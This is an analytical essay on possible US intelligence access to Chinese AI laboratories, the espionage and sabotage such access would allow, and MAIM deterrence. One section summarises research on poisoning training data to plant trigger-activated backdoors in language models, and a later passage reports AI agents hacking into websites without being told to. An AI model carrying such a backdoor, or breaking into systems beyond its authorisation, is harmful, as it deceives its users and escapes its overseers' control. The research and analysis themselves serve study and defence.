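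The government doesn't normally publish what its spies find, so all this is not strong evidence against secret access. If the NSA had copied Huawei's production figures or DeepSeek's hardware records, few officials would be allowed to see them. The Commerce Department would go on publishing estimates from open sources, because publishing the true figure could reveal to the MSS which file had been copied. The officials who expressed surprise at DeepSeek may not have had clearance to see such records, and any who had seen them would have had to hide what they knew.

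Policy mistakes are somewhat better evidence than statements, because a government has less reason to act against what it secretly knows than to speak against it. CSIS describes a serious mistake, but it has no bearing on access to Chinese companies because it concerned an American one. The officials who wrote the October 2022 export limits didn't realise that Nvidia could quickly modify finished chips to comply with them, and the NSA would not have been spying on Nvidia.

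### What named experts think

Almost no named experts have said publicly whether they think the United States has access to Chinese AI systems today. None appears to have claimed to know of an implant in a leading laboratory, or to have argued in detail that there isn't one.

Cary comes closest to saying that access exists, but he was talking about the Tianjin centre's data, and he inferred access from motive and weak defences.

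Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk comes closest to the opposite view. She thinks China could hide an advanced model fairly easily, because so many Chinese companies now train and run AI that one more system wouldn't stand out. She also notes that Mao's government built industrial cities in remote regions to hide them from the Americans and Soviets. She thinks staffing would be the hard part, because China's best AI researchers are a small circle and many have worked abroad. Her argument is strong when the observers are satellites and market analysts, but weaker if an intelligence service is already reading those researchers' email.

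Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, said it was "quite possible" that China privately has very good models. He was warning Americans against overconfidence, and did not say what the NSA might know. Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) predicts how well leading American and Chinese AI companies will protect their models and research secrets, which is a different question from whether anyone has already broken in.

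One would expect this shortage of opinions whether or not the NSA has access, because serving officers can't discuss it, former officers remain bound by secrecy, and everyone else is working from the same limited public record.

### The three claims

Foreign services have almost certainly penetrated some Chinese government networks, though no public document proves it for a named ministry. If they hadn't, every foreign service, including the NSA in the years when it was reading Huawei's email, would have failed against every Chinese ministry, agency and provincial office. The Chinese security company 360 told *Global Times* that it had identified 60 foreign hacking groups. Even if 360 was wrong about most of them, one successful intrusion into a government network by any of the others would be enough to make the claim true.

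Foreign services are probably inside some Chinese computing centres now, though this is almost entirely inference. China has many centres, their security is often poor, and AI tools have made attacks less work. No public evidence shows a state intruder in any particular centre today. Someone who thinks that Chinese defenders have improved greatly since 2013, or that foreign services don't bother with provincial sites, could reasonably put the chance close to even.

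It is plausible but unproven that a foreign service has lasting access to the leading laboratories' training systems and weights. For any one laboratory, this is probably false, because several things have to be true at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a foreign service has ever got into a laboratory's network. If it has, there is a 50% chance that it is still there, then a 40% chance that it has reached the training systems, and then an 80% chance that it can read the weights. The chance that all four are true is 8%. Across five such laboratories, the chance that at least one is compromised in this way would be 34% if the compromises were independent, and lower if the laboratories share the same strengths.

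A top-priority operation against one laboratory might do much better than that. But if a laboratory publishes its weights, the NSA may be more interested in its email, source code and experiment records. Qi'anxin says NightEagle went after email and source code. The weaker claim that a foreign service has at some point read the email or copied the code of some Chinese AI companies is therefore more likely true than false. Some public technical evidence also supports it, although that evidence comes from one Chinese company.

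## What access would let an intruder learn, copy or damage

A foreign service could learn a lot about a single company from the email and source code that NightEagle reportedly targeted, but much less about what China's leaders intend to do with AI. The value of access depends on whose network it is and on whether the intruder reads, copies or damages what is there.

### What an intruder could learn

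A laboratory's network would help with most of the questions a foreign service is likely to ask, but it would rarely answer one completely:

| Question | What a laboratory's network might show | What probably only government systems would show |
|---|---|---|
| How good are the unreleased models? | Internal test results, failed experiments, planned release dates | Whether ministries got a model early, and what they did with it |
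| How many chips are there? | The laboratory's own and rented chips | National totals and the chips in military data centres |
| What will be trained next? | Budgets, schedules, experiment plans | State orders and promises of computing power |
| Who are the military customers? | Contracts, special versions, requests for technical help | Classified purchases, and how well the systems work in use |
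| Have Chinese companies used stolen US technology? | Stored answers from American models, and the accounts that collected them | Whether officials ordered, approved or supplied it |
| What do China's leaders intend? | What company managers think officials want | Policy papers, military plans, records of meetings |

Secret access to a model is most useful before its release, because afterwards anyone can test it. Internal test results would also show whether a company was holding back a stronger model than the ones it sells, a possibility Alex Stamos raised.

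An intruder could count chips more easily than an outside analyst could, because the software that assigns jobs to chips needs an accurate list of them. The high end of ChinaTalk's outside estimate of China's compute is more than twice the low end. An intruder with lists from the few largest companies could narrow that range considerably.

Some information about military customers is already public. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted systems to detect American ships and submarines, support commanders' decisions, and create and recognise deepfakes. It also sought advanced American-designed chips. Most projects had small budgets and gave suppliers three to six months.

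These requests include no classified documents and no major weapons systems. They show what the PLA wanted to buy, but not whether the product worked. An intruder in the network of the company that won the contract might find that out. But if a military contractor downloads an open-weight model and adapts it, the laboratory that made the model may have no record of the customer.

A laboratory's files would be better evidence of distillation than the queries American companies receive, because those companies can't always tell who sent them. The US agencies that accused six Chinese companies of distillation said the companies had spread their queries across several providers to avoid detection, according to Defense One. Some used resellers that hide who the customer is. A laboratory's records could show which accounts it used, which answers it kept and which models it trained on them.

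An intruder in a regulator's network could learn about many companies at once. The Cyberspace Administration of China keeps a registry of all public-facing AI products, and Remler reports that developers must submit documents and pass a security assessment before launch. Chinese rules also give the authorities access to training data and model weights. The regulator may not keep copies of either, and the registry may not cover models that a company uses only internally. Still, an intelligence service that wanted a broad picture might learn more from the regulator than from any one laboratory.

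Leaders' intentions are the hardest to learn, partly because a few people may settle them in conversation and write little down. An intruder in an AI laboratory's network could see some decisions take effect. If Beijing told companies to stop publishing model weights, for example, the order would probably appear in executives' email, perhaps without the reasons. But full access to DeepSeek's network would not show whether Xi Jinping planned to use AI in a war over Taiwan.

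### Why copied Chinese weights are worth less than American ones

The NSA can download most of the best Chinese models, and these trail American ones. In its latest general estimate, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its index of model ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The highest-scoring open models in the data are Chinese. In an earlier comparison of the two countries, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

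Other measures of the gap give different impressions. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the two countries' best models at only 2.7%, but even a small difference in scores can take months to close. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, argues that the gap between open and closed models is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. It also notes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because the companies that host open models sometimes run them badly.

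On any of these estimates, an American company that obtained the best Chinese model would have a weaker model than the best American ones, while a Chinese company that stole the best American model would gain several months at once and save the cost of training it. That saving matters because Chinese developers have much less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

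The US government also has less freedom to pass stolen models to companies. President Biden's 2022 executive order barred American agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give US companies a competitive advantage. The NSA could still study a Chinese model for national security reasons.

Chinese companies keep some weights private, but those models aren't necessarily better than the published ones. In Epoch AI's data from spring 2026, Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which customers could use only online, scored 149. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download, scored 152. The difference is well within the margin of error.

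An unreleased model is a more interesting target than a published one, because the NSA could test a copy itself instead of relying on the company's own results. The benefit may not last long. If the company published the weights two months later, the theft would have given the NSA only two months' warning.

A Chinese military model can be worth copying even if it is worse than its American equivalent, because Chinese forces depend on it. With a copy of a model that finds ships in satellite images, the US Navy could privately test which disguises hide ships from it. If the PLA updated the model, the Navy would need a new copy to keep its results current.

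The same reasoning applies to models that specialise in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks in October 2026. But GLM-5.3 was already good enough to be dangerous. It turned Firefox security fixes, which developers had published before users received the update, into working exploits for about $1,000 each. If the MSS had a stronger private model, the NSA could run a copy against American software, see which flaws Chinese hackers were likely to find, and warn the makers.

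### American secrets that could be stolen twice

A foreign intruder in a Chinese network might also find American secrets. The distillation allegations concern answers from American models, which are much less sensitive than the models' weights. There is no public evidence that China has stolen the weights of a leading American model. If it did, an intruder could steal them from whichever copy was less well protected.

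Suppose, with invented numbers, that Russia has a 5% chance each year of stealing a model from its American developer. If a Chinese laboratory also held a copy, and Russia had a 20% chance of stealing it from there, its chance of stealing the model from at least one of them would be 24%. North Korea or a criminal like the Tianjin seller might get the model from the Chinese laboratory even if they couldn't break into the American company.

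The NSA copied files that Chinese hackers had stolen from the United Nations. The UN's security could not stop this second theft because the files had already left its network.

The United States would have a strong reason to search Chinese systems for its own stolen secrets, to learn what had been taken and how. Deleting the stolen files would probably achieve little, because the thief would usually have other copies. If a Chinese company used stolen American methods to improve a model and then published the weights, third parties could benefit from those methods without stealing anything.

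### Stopping a training run

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) bases MAIM, its theory of deterrence, on the "relative ease" of sabotaging AI projects. The options it describes range from covert operations that degrade training runs to physical attacks on data centres. Stopping a run is probably the easiest sabotage for an intruder who controls the cluster, but it is also one of the easiest to recover from.

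Large training runs often stop even without sabotage. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained its largest Llama 3 model on as many as 16,384 Nvidia chips and counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Laboratories prepare for this by regularly saving checkpoints, which contain the model and everything else needed to resume training. Despite the interruptions, Meta's cluster did useful training more than 90% of the time.

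If a laboratory saves a checkpoint every hour, it would lose at most an hour of work in a sudden halt, plus the time needed to restart. If a saboteur also destroyed every checkpoint 40 days into a 60-day run, the laboratory would lose 40 days of work, but one recent copy on a disconnected disk would preserve most of it. An attack on the machines could disrupt training for longer, because the laboratory would have to repair them before it could use its checkpoints.

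Spare capacity also helps, because a company with several clusters could move its most important run and delay less urgent work. Chinese laboratories may find this harder than American ones because they have less computing power and US rules limit what they can rent abroad. The same rules make destroyed chips harder to replace. The same physical damage would therefore probably delay a Chinese laboratory longer than an American one.

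### Producing wrong results without anyone noticing

Hidden damage can be worse than obvious damage, because the victim keeps building on bad work. If engineers discover that someone began altering a training run three weeks earlier, they can't trust any checkpoint saved since then and may have to go back to the last one they know is good.

States were working on this kind of sabotage two decades ago. SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a malicious program from 2005 that subtly changed the results of high-precision calculations. The program could spread to other computers in the same facility, so that checking a result on a separate computer would produce the same wrong answer.

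The origin of fast16 is uncertain. A leaked NSA file listed it among programs the agency's hackers might come across, with the instruction "Nothing to see here – carry on". SecurityWeek reports that the United States may have developed it, though the instruction would also fit an ally's program.

SentinelOne compared the search patterns in the fast16 malware with old software and found the closest matches in three engineering programs. One was PKPM, a program developed by the China Academy of Building Research that engineers use to design buildings, bridges and dams, according to the Chinese security firm Antiy. Antiy's *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities* treats all three programs as deliberate targets. SentinelOne is more cautious and has not identified all the software that fast16 was meant to alter. The PKPM match suggests that China may have been among the targets,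 but doesn't show that the malware ever ran there.

Introducing small errors into calculations would work better against a scientific supercomputing centre than an AI laboratory. Such errors can make a simulation of a bridge or warhead give the wrong answer. AI training already uses low-precision arithmetic and tolerates a lot of random error, so tiny changes might have no effect. Larger ones would probably show up in performance checks, because laboratories monitor how well a model is learning throughout a run and can use smaller models to predict how a large one should perform.

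A saboteur could instead aim for a loss small enough to pass as bad luck. Sabotage that slowed all of a laboratory's work by 5% would delay it by about 18 days a year, so adding four months to the laboratory's lag would take more than six years. The method might be more useful against a laboratory that was adopting unfamiliar hardware, because its engineers would expect technical problems, and these could hide sabotage. In August 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that such problems had stopped DeepSeek from training a new model on Huawei chips, though nothing suggests sabotage in that case.

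Corrupting data carries similar risks for the attacker. Someone with write access could delete useful training examples, add wrong answers or change test scores so that the laboratory abandoned a good idea. Changed scores could waste months of research if nobody repeated the experiment, but laboratories often repeat important ones. An untouched copy of the data would also let them find what had changed.

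### Planting a hidden behaviour

An intruder might plant a backdoor in the model, a hidden behaviour set off by a specific trigger in the input. The backdoor wouldn't lower the model's ordinary test scores, and testers who didn't know the trigger would be unlikely to set it off. One way to plant it is to add examples of the hidden behaviour to the training data, which researchers call poisoning.

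Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many examples this takes. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), they trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a little ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally except after the trigger phrase, when it would produce gibberish.

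A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would have meant about 155,000 documents of this kind. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of that model's training text.

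The study has several limits:

- **Behaviour.** Producing gibberish is simple and easy to measure. Souly and colleagues also made models switch from English to German or answer harmful requests after a trigger, but they didn't test anything like sabotaging a computer program only for a military user.
- **Later training.** After the initial training, companies train models further to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. The study didn't test whether a backdoor from the initial training would survive this. In the German experiment, more training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor.
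- **Size.** DeepSeek's V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as the largest model in the study.

An outsider can sometimes poison a model without a break-in, because laboratories train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. But that text could end up in American models as well. An intruder with write access could poison a single Chinese laboratory's data, and could do it late in training, when fewer clean examples would follow. The smaller datasets used after the initial training may be a better target. When Souly and colleagues poisoned data at that stage, success again depended mainly on the number of bad examples, even with 100,000 clean ones.

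If the laboratory published the poisoned model, American companies and allied governments could download it. The attacker would then have to either warn them, which might reveal the operation, or leave them exposed. Remler reports that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than their American counterparts to follow malicious instructions, so an attacker might be able to make them misbehave without poisoning the model.

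### What Stuxnet achieved

The best-known successful sabotage of this kind is Stuxnet's attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges at Natanz. Centrifuges spin very fast and break if their speed is wrong. Stuxnet changed the speed while showing operators normal readings, so they didn't know why the machines were failing. According to Antiy, which cites American and Dutch press investigations, US intelligence used a Dutch intelligence service to get an early version into the plant in 2007. A security company in Belarus discovered a later version in June 2010.

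The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group that follows Iran's nuclear programme, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz. The *Washington Post* reported in 2011 that Iran had replaced the broken machines within months, and that its enriched uranium output held steady or rose slightly in 2010. The *New York Times* reported in 2012 that some American officials thought the operation had delayed the programme by 18 months to two years, but that others were sceptical. Steady output doesn't show that Stuxnet had no effect, because Iran might have expanded faster without it.

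Stuxnet broke centrifuges that Iran had to rebuild. Most sabotage of an AI project would damage files or interrupt work, and a laboratory with good backups could recover from that more easily. But a delay of a few months would matter more in AI than in a nuclear program, because the best open models may be only a few months behind the best closed ones.

*The End of the Gray Zone?* (Bahrami, Chang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effects of past cyber operations were often temporary and reversible. Examples include Stuxnet and, at the start of the 2022 invasion, Russia's attack on Ukrainian communications and energy systems, from which Ukraine recovered quickly. The paper argues that AI could change this by letting an attacker strike again faster than the victim can recover.

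Repeated attacks could keep a computing cluster out of use if the attacker can get back in each time. If a cluster takes three days to restore, an attack every 30 days still leaves it working 90% of the time, but an attack every three days keeps it permanently offline. However, each attack gives the defender new evidence about how the attacker got in, and AI tools can speed up repairs. The argument for repeated attacks so far rests on past cases and tests of AI hacking ability, not on any campaign that has kept a large data centre offline.

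### Using access or keeping it

Intruders may avoid sabotage mainly because they want to keep collecting information, and an attack tends to reveal their access. If Chinese defenders had a 5% chance each month of finding an implant, it would last 20 months on average. If an attack exposed the implant, the NSA would lose those 20 months of information, perhaps in exchange for delaying one training run by a week.

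The choice would look different if the NSA expected to lose the access soon anyway, or if a war made a short interruption valuable. Timing would then be a problem, which it wasn't for Stuxnet because it could break centrifuges whenever the opportunity arose. Bahrami and colleagues quote a 2017 Pentagon advisory report warning that nobody can store cyber weapons "with confidence that they will work when needed". A routine software update might remove the flaw a weapon depends on.

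Such timing is possible. Bahrami and colleagues say American cyber operations briefly cut the power in Caracas while US forces were entering Venezuela. But they point out that this was one operation against a much weaker opponent and may not be repeatable. China would be a harder target, and its engineers could study the attack afterwards and reuse the attacker's tools.

### Harm to civilians

An attack on a shared cloud could disrupt hospitals, banks and shops that rent machines there, while an attack on a laboratory with its own cluster might affect few people outside the company. In November 2023 a fault at Alibaba's cloud division disrupted some of China's most popular shopping and messaging apps for about three hours.

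Longer failures do more harm. In September 2025 a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre took 647 systems offline, including postal and banking services, and destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files that had no backup. Nobody attacked the centre, but a saboteur who damaged a similar one in China could cause much the same disruption, even if they were targeting only one military customer.

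A careful attacker can limit the damage by writing malware that acts only on particular machines. Stuxnet infected about 100,000 computers, roughly 40% of them outside Iran, but did little harm to most because it was designed to sabotage only equipment like that at Natanz. This precaution is harder to apply in an attack on power or cooling, which all of a data centre's customers share.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building AI data centres far from cities, so that a physical attack would kill fewer people. China already wants many of its largest data centres in remote regions. But an attack there could still harm people in cities, because a hospital in Shanghai may depend on a server in Guizhou. In wartime, international law forbids attacks expected to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage, and an attacker who doesn't know who uses a data centre can't estimate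 that harm well.

Secretly altered results could be more dangerous than an outage, because people would keep relying on them. If malware like fast16 altered the design of a bridge or dam, the structure might fail years later. By then the attacker might have lost access to the computers and be unable to tell which designs were unsafe.

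## What compromise would mean for the United States and China

Neither China nor the United States can be sure who has access to its AI systems, or prove that its training centres are free of the other's implants. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this shared vulnerability could help keep the peace, but their critics think it could just as easily start a war.

### How MAIM would work

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is named after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one. A state with AI far ahead of its rivals' might use it to dominate them, for example by finding their nuclear submarines or destroying their infrastructure with a cyberweapon. Or it might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone. Because rivals have reason to fear for their survival in both cases, Hendrycks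 and colleagues expect them to sabotage the AI project before it succeeds, and think sabotaging it is much easier than protecting it. If leaders on all sides believe this, none will try to dominate the others, because they will expect to fail.

The responses form a ladder, on which an intelligence service's existing access would be most useful near the bottom:

| Step | Examples | What an implant could contribute |
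|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading staff messages, hacking phones | All that is needed |
| Covert sabotage | Corrupting data, quietly degrading a training run, making chips fail more often | All that is needed, if it can change files |
| Open cyberattack | Deleting code, attacking cooling or power | All that is needed, if it reaches the right systems |
| Physical attack | Striking data centres or the power plants that supply them | Help in choosing the target |
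| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres, threatening targets unrelated to AI | Very little |

The paper's ladder puts stealing model weights on the same step as covert sabotage, although copying a file damages nothing. An agency that copied a Chinese laboratory's weights might therefore think it was only spying, while Beijing thought the agency had gone further.

MAIM depends on each side being able to see and reach the other's projects. A government that can't see them won't know when to act, and may attack a harmless chatbot service by mistake. If it can't reach them, its threats aren't credible. MAIM would therefore require foreign access to Chinese AI systems rather than prohibit it. Hendrycks and colleagues say a zero-day in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace chat program, is enough to spy on most AI companies. This applies more to American companies than to Chinese ones, many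 of which use domestic programs such as Feishu and DingTalk.

The theory also requires both sides to stay vulnerable. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences, so that neither would feel safe enough to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings not to fortify AI data centres. They also want companies to protect model weights from terrorists and criminals, which is hard to do while leaving data centres unfortified.

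### Whether each side could see enough

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes the conflict between those aims. Security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough to let rival states in, which is roughly SL3 or SL4 on RAND's scale. The leading Chinese laboratories are probably a little below that range, which exposes them to the NSA but perhaps also to criminals. American proposals to reach SL5 would take US laboratories above it, and China might then see the stronger security as preparation for a bid for dominance.

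Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that believes advanced AI will probably cause human extinction and wants an international halt. They treat MAIM as one possible future, rate its risk of war as high and say they don't know how stable it would be. In their analysis, much depends on breakout time, the time a state needs to move secretly from a permitted level of AI to a dangerous one. A rival has to notice, decide and act within that time.

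Suppose a secret Chinese project takes six months and the NSA has a 20% chance of noticing it in any month. The chance of noticing it before it finishes is 74%. If Washington needs two months to decide on sabotage and carry it out, the NSA must notice within four months, and the chance falls to 59%. If better AI also shortens the project to three months, the NSA must notice within the first month, and the chance falls to 20%.

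Training runs on many thousands of chips are fairly easy to detect. Barnett and Scher worry more about dangerous abilities that come from a small amount of extra training on an existing model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that better chips and algorithms will reduce the need for large data centres, and that developers may learn to spread training over many sites. They conclude that sabotage could slow AI but probably couldn't stop it permanently.

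Hendrycks and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They suggest that AI systems could inspect a rival's data centre and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing secrets. This could still work when AI needs fewer chips, but they admit the idea is speculative. It also requires the rival to declare the data centre and let the inspectors in.

### Where the red line would be

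A threat deters only if the other side knows what would trigger it. Barnett and Scher say a red line has to be clearly communicated, possible to monitor, and tied to something the threatening state wants to prevent. One red line they give as an example is training a model with a certain level of hacking ability.

American companies have since built models that would probably have crossed such a line if anyone had drawn it in 2025. As far as is publicly known, no government has sabotaged those projects. China may not regard them as bids for dominance, or it may have sabotaged some without anyone noticing. But the lack of any visible response counts against the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that MAIM "already describes" relations between the AI powers.

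Hendrycks and Adam Khoja are most worried about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and their 2025 reply to critics centres on deterring it. Such a recursion is a better candidate for a red line than model size because it is closer to the danger. But companies hand research over to AI gradually, and it isn't obvious whether the line should be at half of the work or nearly all of it. An intruder would also need detailed access to a laboratory to measure how much of the research AI was doing.

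### Hardened data centres and retaliation

Burying a data centre would protect it from most missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that building one underground could take three to five times as long as usual and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They add that insiders and hackers could still get in.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think hackers might soon be unable to break in, because a well-funded project could use large numbers of AI systems to fix its software and watch for intruders. If cyberattacks stopped working, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. A government that wrongly believed a data centre was training a dangerous model might then bomb it and risk nuclear war. They also note that even countries with strong hacking forces have carried out few very damaging cyberattacks in wars.

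Sabotage that does little damage is also a weak deterrent. Suppose a government gains nine points if its project succeeds and loses only one if the project is sabotaged, because its engineers can restore a saved copy and lose only a few weeks. The project is then worth attempting unless the chance of sabotage is above 90%. If sabotage meant losing nine points, a chance above 50% would be enough to deter the government. Physical destruction would cause a loss that large, but threats of it are less believable because the attacker would risk a war.

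In a 2025 commentary, RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also questioned whether MAIM would be stable. The nuclear comparison is weak partly because under MAD, states threatened to retaliate after an attack, while MAIM requires a state to attack first, against a project that has not yet harmed anyone. The victim could then retaliate. The United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute, so it has more data centres to lose than China, although China would find it harder to replace destroyed chips.

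Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't reject deterrence altogether. They think an unrestrained race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater. Deterrence might give safety researchers more time, or it might encourage governments to build AI that is designed to defeat a rival and therefore seeks power.

### A secret implant deters nobody

Hendrycks and colleagues say each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge", but specific access is useful only while it remains secret. An NSA implant in a Chinese training cluster would give Beijing no reason to hold back if Beijing didn't know about it, and Chinese engineers would remove it if Washington revealed it.

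A government can get around this by advertising its general ability. In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported, citing current and former officials, that the United States had placed potentially crippling malware in Russia's power grid. The article served as a warning without revealing where the malware was. President Trump may have had a similar effect in November 2026 when, as Gulf News reports, he told Fox News that the United States and China spied on each other and that he thought the United States was better at it. His remark is consistent with deep access to Chinese systems, but also with no access to AI laboratories.

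A vague boast could also make China search every network, including ones the NSA has never entered, and take precautions that make the NSA's job harder everywhere.

### Why spying looks like preparation for an attack

*The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, by Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, applies an old idea about arms races to hacking. In a security dilemma, a state acts to protect itself, its neighbour feels threatened and responds, and both end up less safe. Buchanan argues that hacking worsens the problem for two reasons. States have to break in long before they need the access, so they prepare for wars that may never happen. They also have defensive reasons to enter a rival's networks, such as learning which attacks it is planning.

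The NSA succeeded in tapping Chinese signals intelligence and could have used that access to warn the victims of Chinese hacking. But Chinese officials who discovered the access would have had no way to tell whether the NSA also planned to disrupt their operations in a war.

An implant is harder to interpret than most military preparations. Troops near a border take days to move and are visible in satellite images. An implant that has only copied email for a year could receive new instructions and delete files within minutes. Even if investigators knew exactly what it had done, they wouldn't know what its operators intended to do next.

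American leaders could face the same uncertainty. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise in July 2026 in which members of Congress defended US transport networks during an imaginary Taiwan crisis in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 Chinese hacking operations played Beijing. Its attacks on west coast ports caused delays of three to five days. Such delays would give China time, partly because American leaders would have to work out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. The organisers chose the targets and trained the agent, so the exercise is weak evidence of what China would do, but it shows why a short disruption could matter.

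### An implant in a training centre

Imagine that during a tense month over Taiwan, engineers in Inner Mongolia find an implant at one of China's largest training centres. It has been there for 14 months and contacted its operators two days ago. The MSS thinks the NSA is probably responsible. Investigators would look for signs of its purpose, but most of what they found could support either explanation:

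| What investigators find | How it fits spying | How it fits planned sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Access to experiment records | They show how good the next model is | They show which run is worth attacking |
| Copied network plans | Spies need them to find files | Saboteurs need them to find weak points |
| Access to cooling controls | Heat output shows how busy the chips are | Overheating would stop the machines |
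| Code that deletes saved copies of the model | Hard to explain | Destroying copies makes recovery slower |

The MSS could leave the implant in place, study it and feed it false information. It could instead disconnect the centre and check every machine. Suppose a full check would take two weeks of work and a successful attack would set work back ten weeks. The check is worthwhile if the chance of one is above 20%. In an ordinary month, officials might put that chance at 2% and choose to watch. During the crisis they might put it at 30% and disconnect the centre, even though nothing about the implant has changed.

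If China then ordered checks at all its large data centres, the NSA could lose several sources in a day. American analysts would stop receiving information from Chinese laboratories just as tension was rising, and might conclude that China was hiding a breakthrough or preparing for war. Some would recommend using the remaining implants before China found them too. Each government would see the other's reasonable precautions as aggressive.

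A phone call between Washington and Beijing would be of limited help. If Washington said the implant was only for spying, it would be admitting to the intrusion, and Beijing would have no reason to believe that spying was the only purpose. A denial might be true, because Russia or a criminal could have planted the implant.

The intruder might even be an AI system that nobody told to break in. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into important systems in either country, it was unclear how one government could convince the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack.

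The two governments could reduce the danger by agreeing in advance to keep out of certain systems, such as those that control nuclear weapons or data-centre cooling. Neither could fully verify the other's promise, but an implant in one of these systems would then be a much clearer warning, and one in a laboratory's email would be less alarming.

### What the United States would gain and risk

The main benefit of access would be early warning. If American officials could read a Chinese laboratory's test results, they could learn before a public release that the laboratory had nearly caught up. Many learned this about DeepSeek only from a public release.

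Access might also show that the United States doesn't need to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument in a table of payoffs for two countries, in which only the order of the numbers matters. As supporters of racing see it, a country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both countries hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while its rival races. Racing then gives a country a higher payoff whatever its rival does.

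Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these numbers are too favourable to racing. They lower the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes catastrophes more likely, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, partly because rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its work. With these values, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back. It still does better to race if its rival is certain to race, so the case for restraint depends on the rival responding to it. If racing would certainly provoke China to race, the United States would get 1 by racing. If the United States held back and China then raced with probability *q*, the United States would get 3(1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 1 as long as *q* is below two-thirds. Access to Chinese laboratories and ministries could help American officials estimate *q*.

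Better information doesn't always slow an arms race. In the late 1950s, many Americans feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, US intelligence estimated that it had only 10 to 25 launchers for these missiles. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

Access could also make officials overconfident. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of five Chinese laboratories is hiding a breakthrough, and the NSA sees nothing unusual in the three it has entered. If the breakthrough was equally likely to be in any of the five, the chance that it exists falls to about 9%. But if China knows which three the NSA has entered and keeps its best work in the other two, the chance is still 20%. The NSA may not know which of these situations it is in, and the MSS could mislead it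 further by planting false test results.

Using the information would put its source at risk. When a US official said in February that DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the accusation gave Washington some leverage but also gave DeepSeek a reason to look for the source. An exposed operation could also bring retaliation against American AI companies and would help Beijing persuade other countries to avoid American technology.

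### What China would lose and might gain

China would probably respond to a confirmed intrusion by isolating its training clusters, spreading important work over more sites and replacing foreign technology faster. All of these measures would slow its AI research. If stricter security slowed Chinese research by 10%, China would lose about 1.2 months of progress a year. If nothing else changed, a seven-month lag behind the United States would grow to more than ten months after three years. Spreading the work out would limit what one intruder could damage, but it would give China more sites to defend.

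Doubt about its own models could harm China even more. If an intruder had been able to change a laboratory's files for six months, engineers would have to work out which models and test results they could still trust. Because testing can't rule out hidden behaviour, the PLA might refuse to use a sound model. Foreign customers might also avoid it, and China's open-weight models would lose some of their appeal abroad.

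The United States could create some of this doubt without touching any files, by hinting that it had. The hint would work best if China had recently found a real implant. The hint might also lead China's military to rely on older or less well-tested systems, which could be dangerous for both countries.

A discovered implant would also be useful to China. The government would gain the intruder's tools, a chance to deceive the implant's operators, and stronger evidence for its accusations against the NSA. Laboratories that had resisted strict security rules would find it harder to object.

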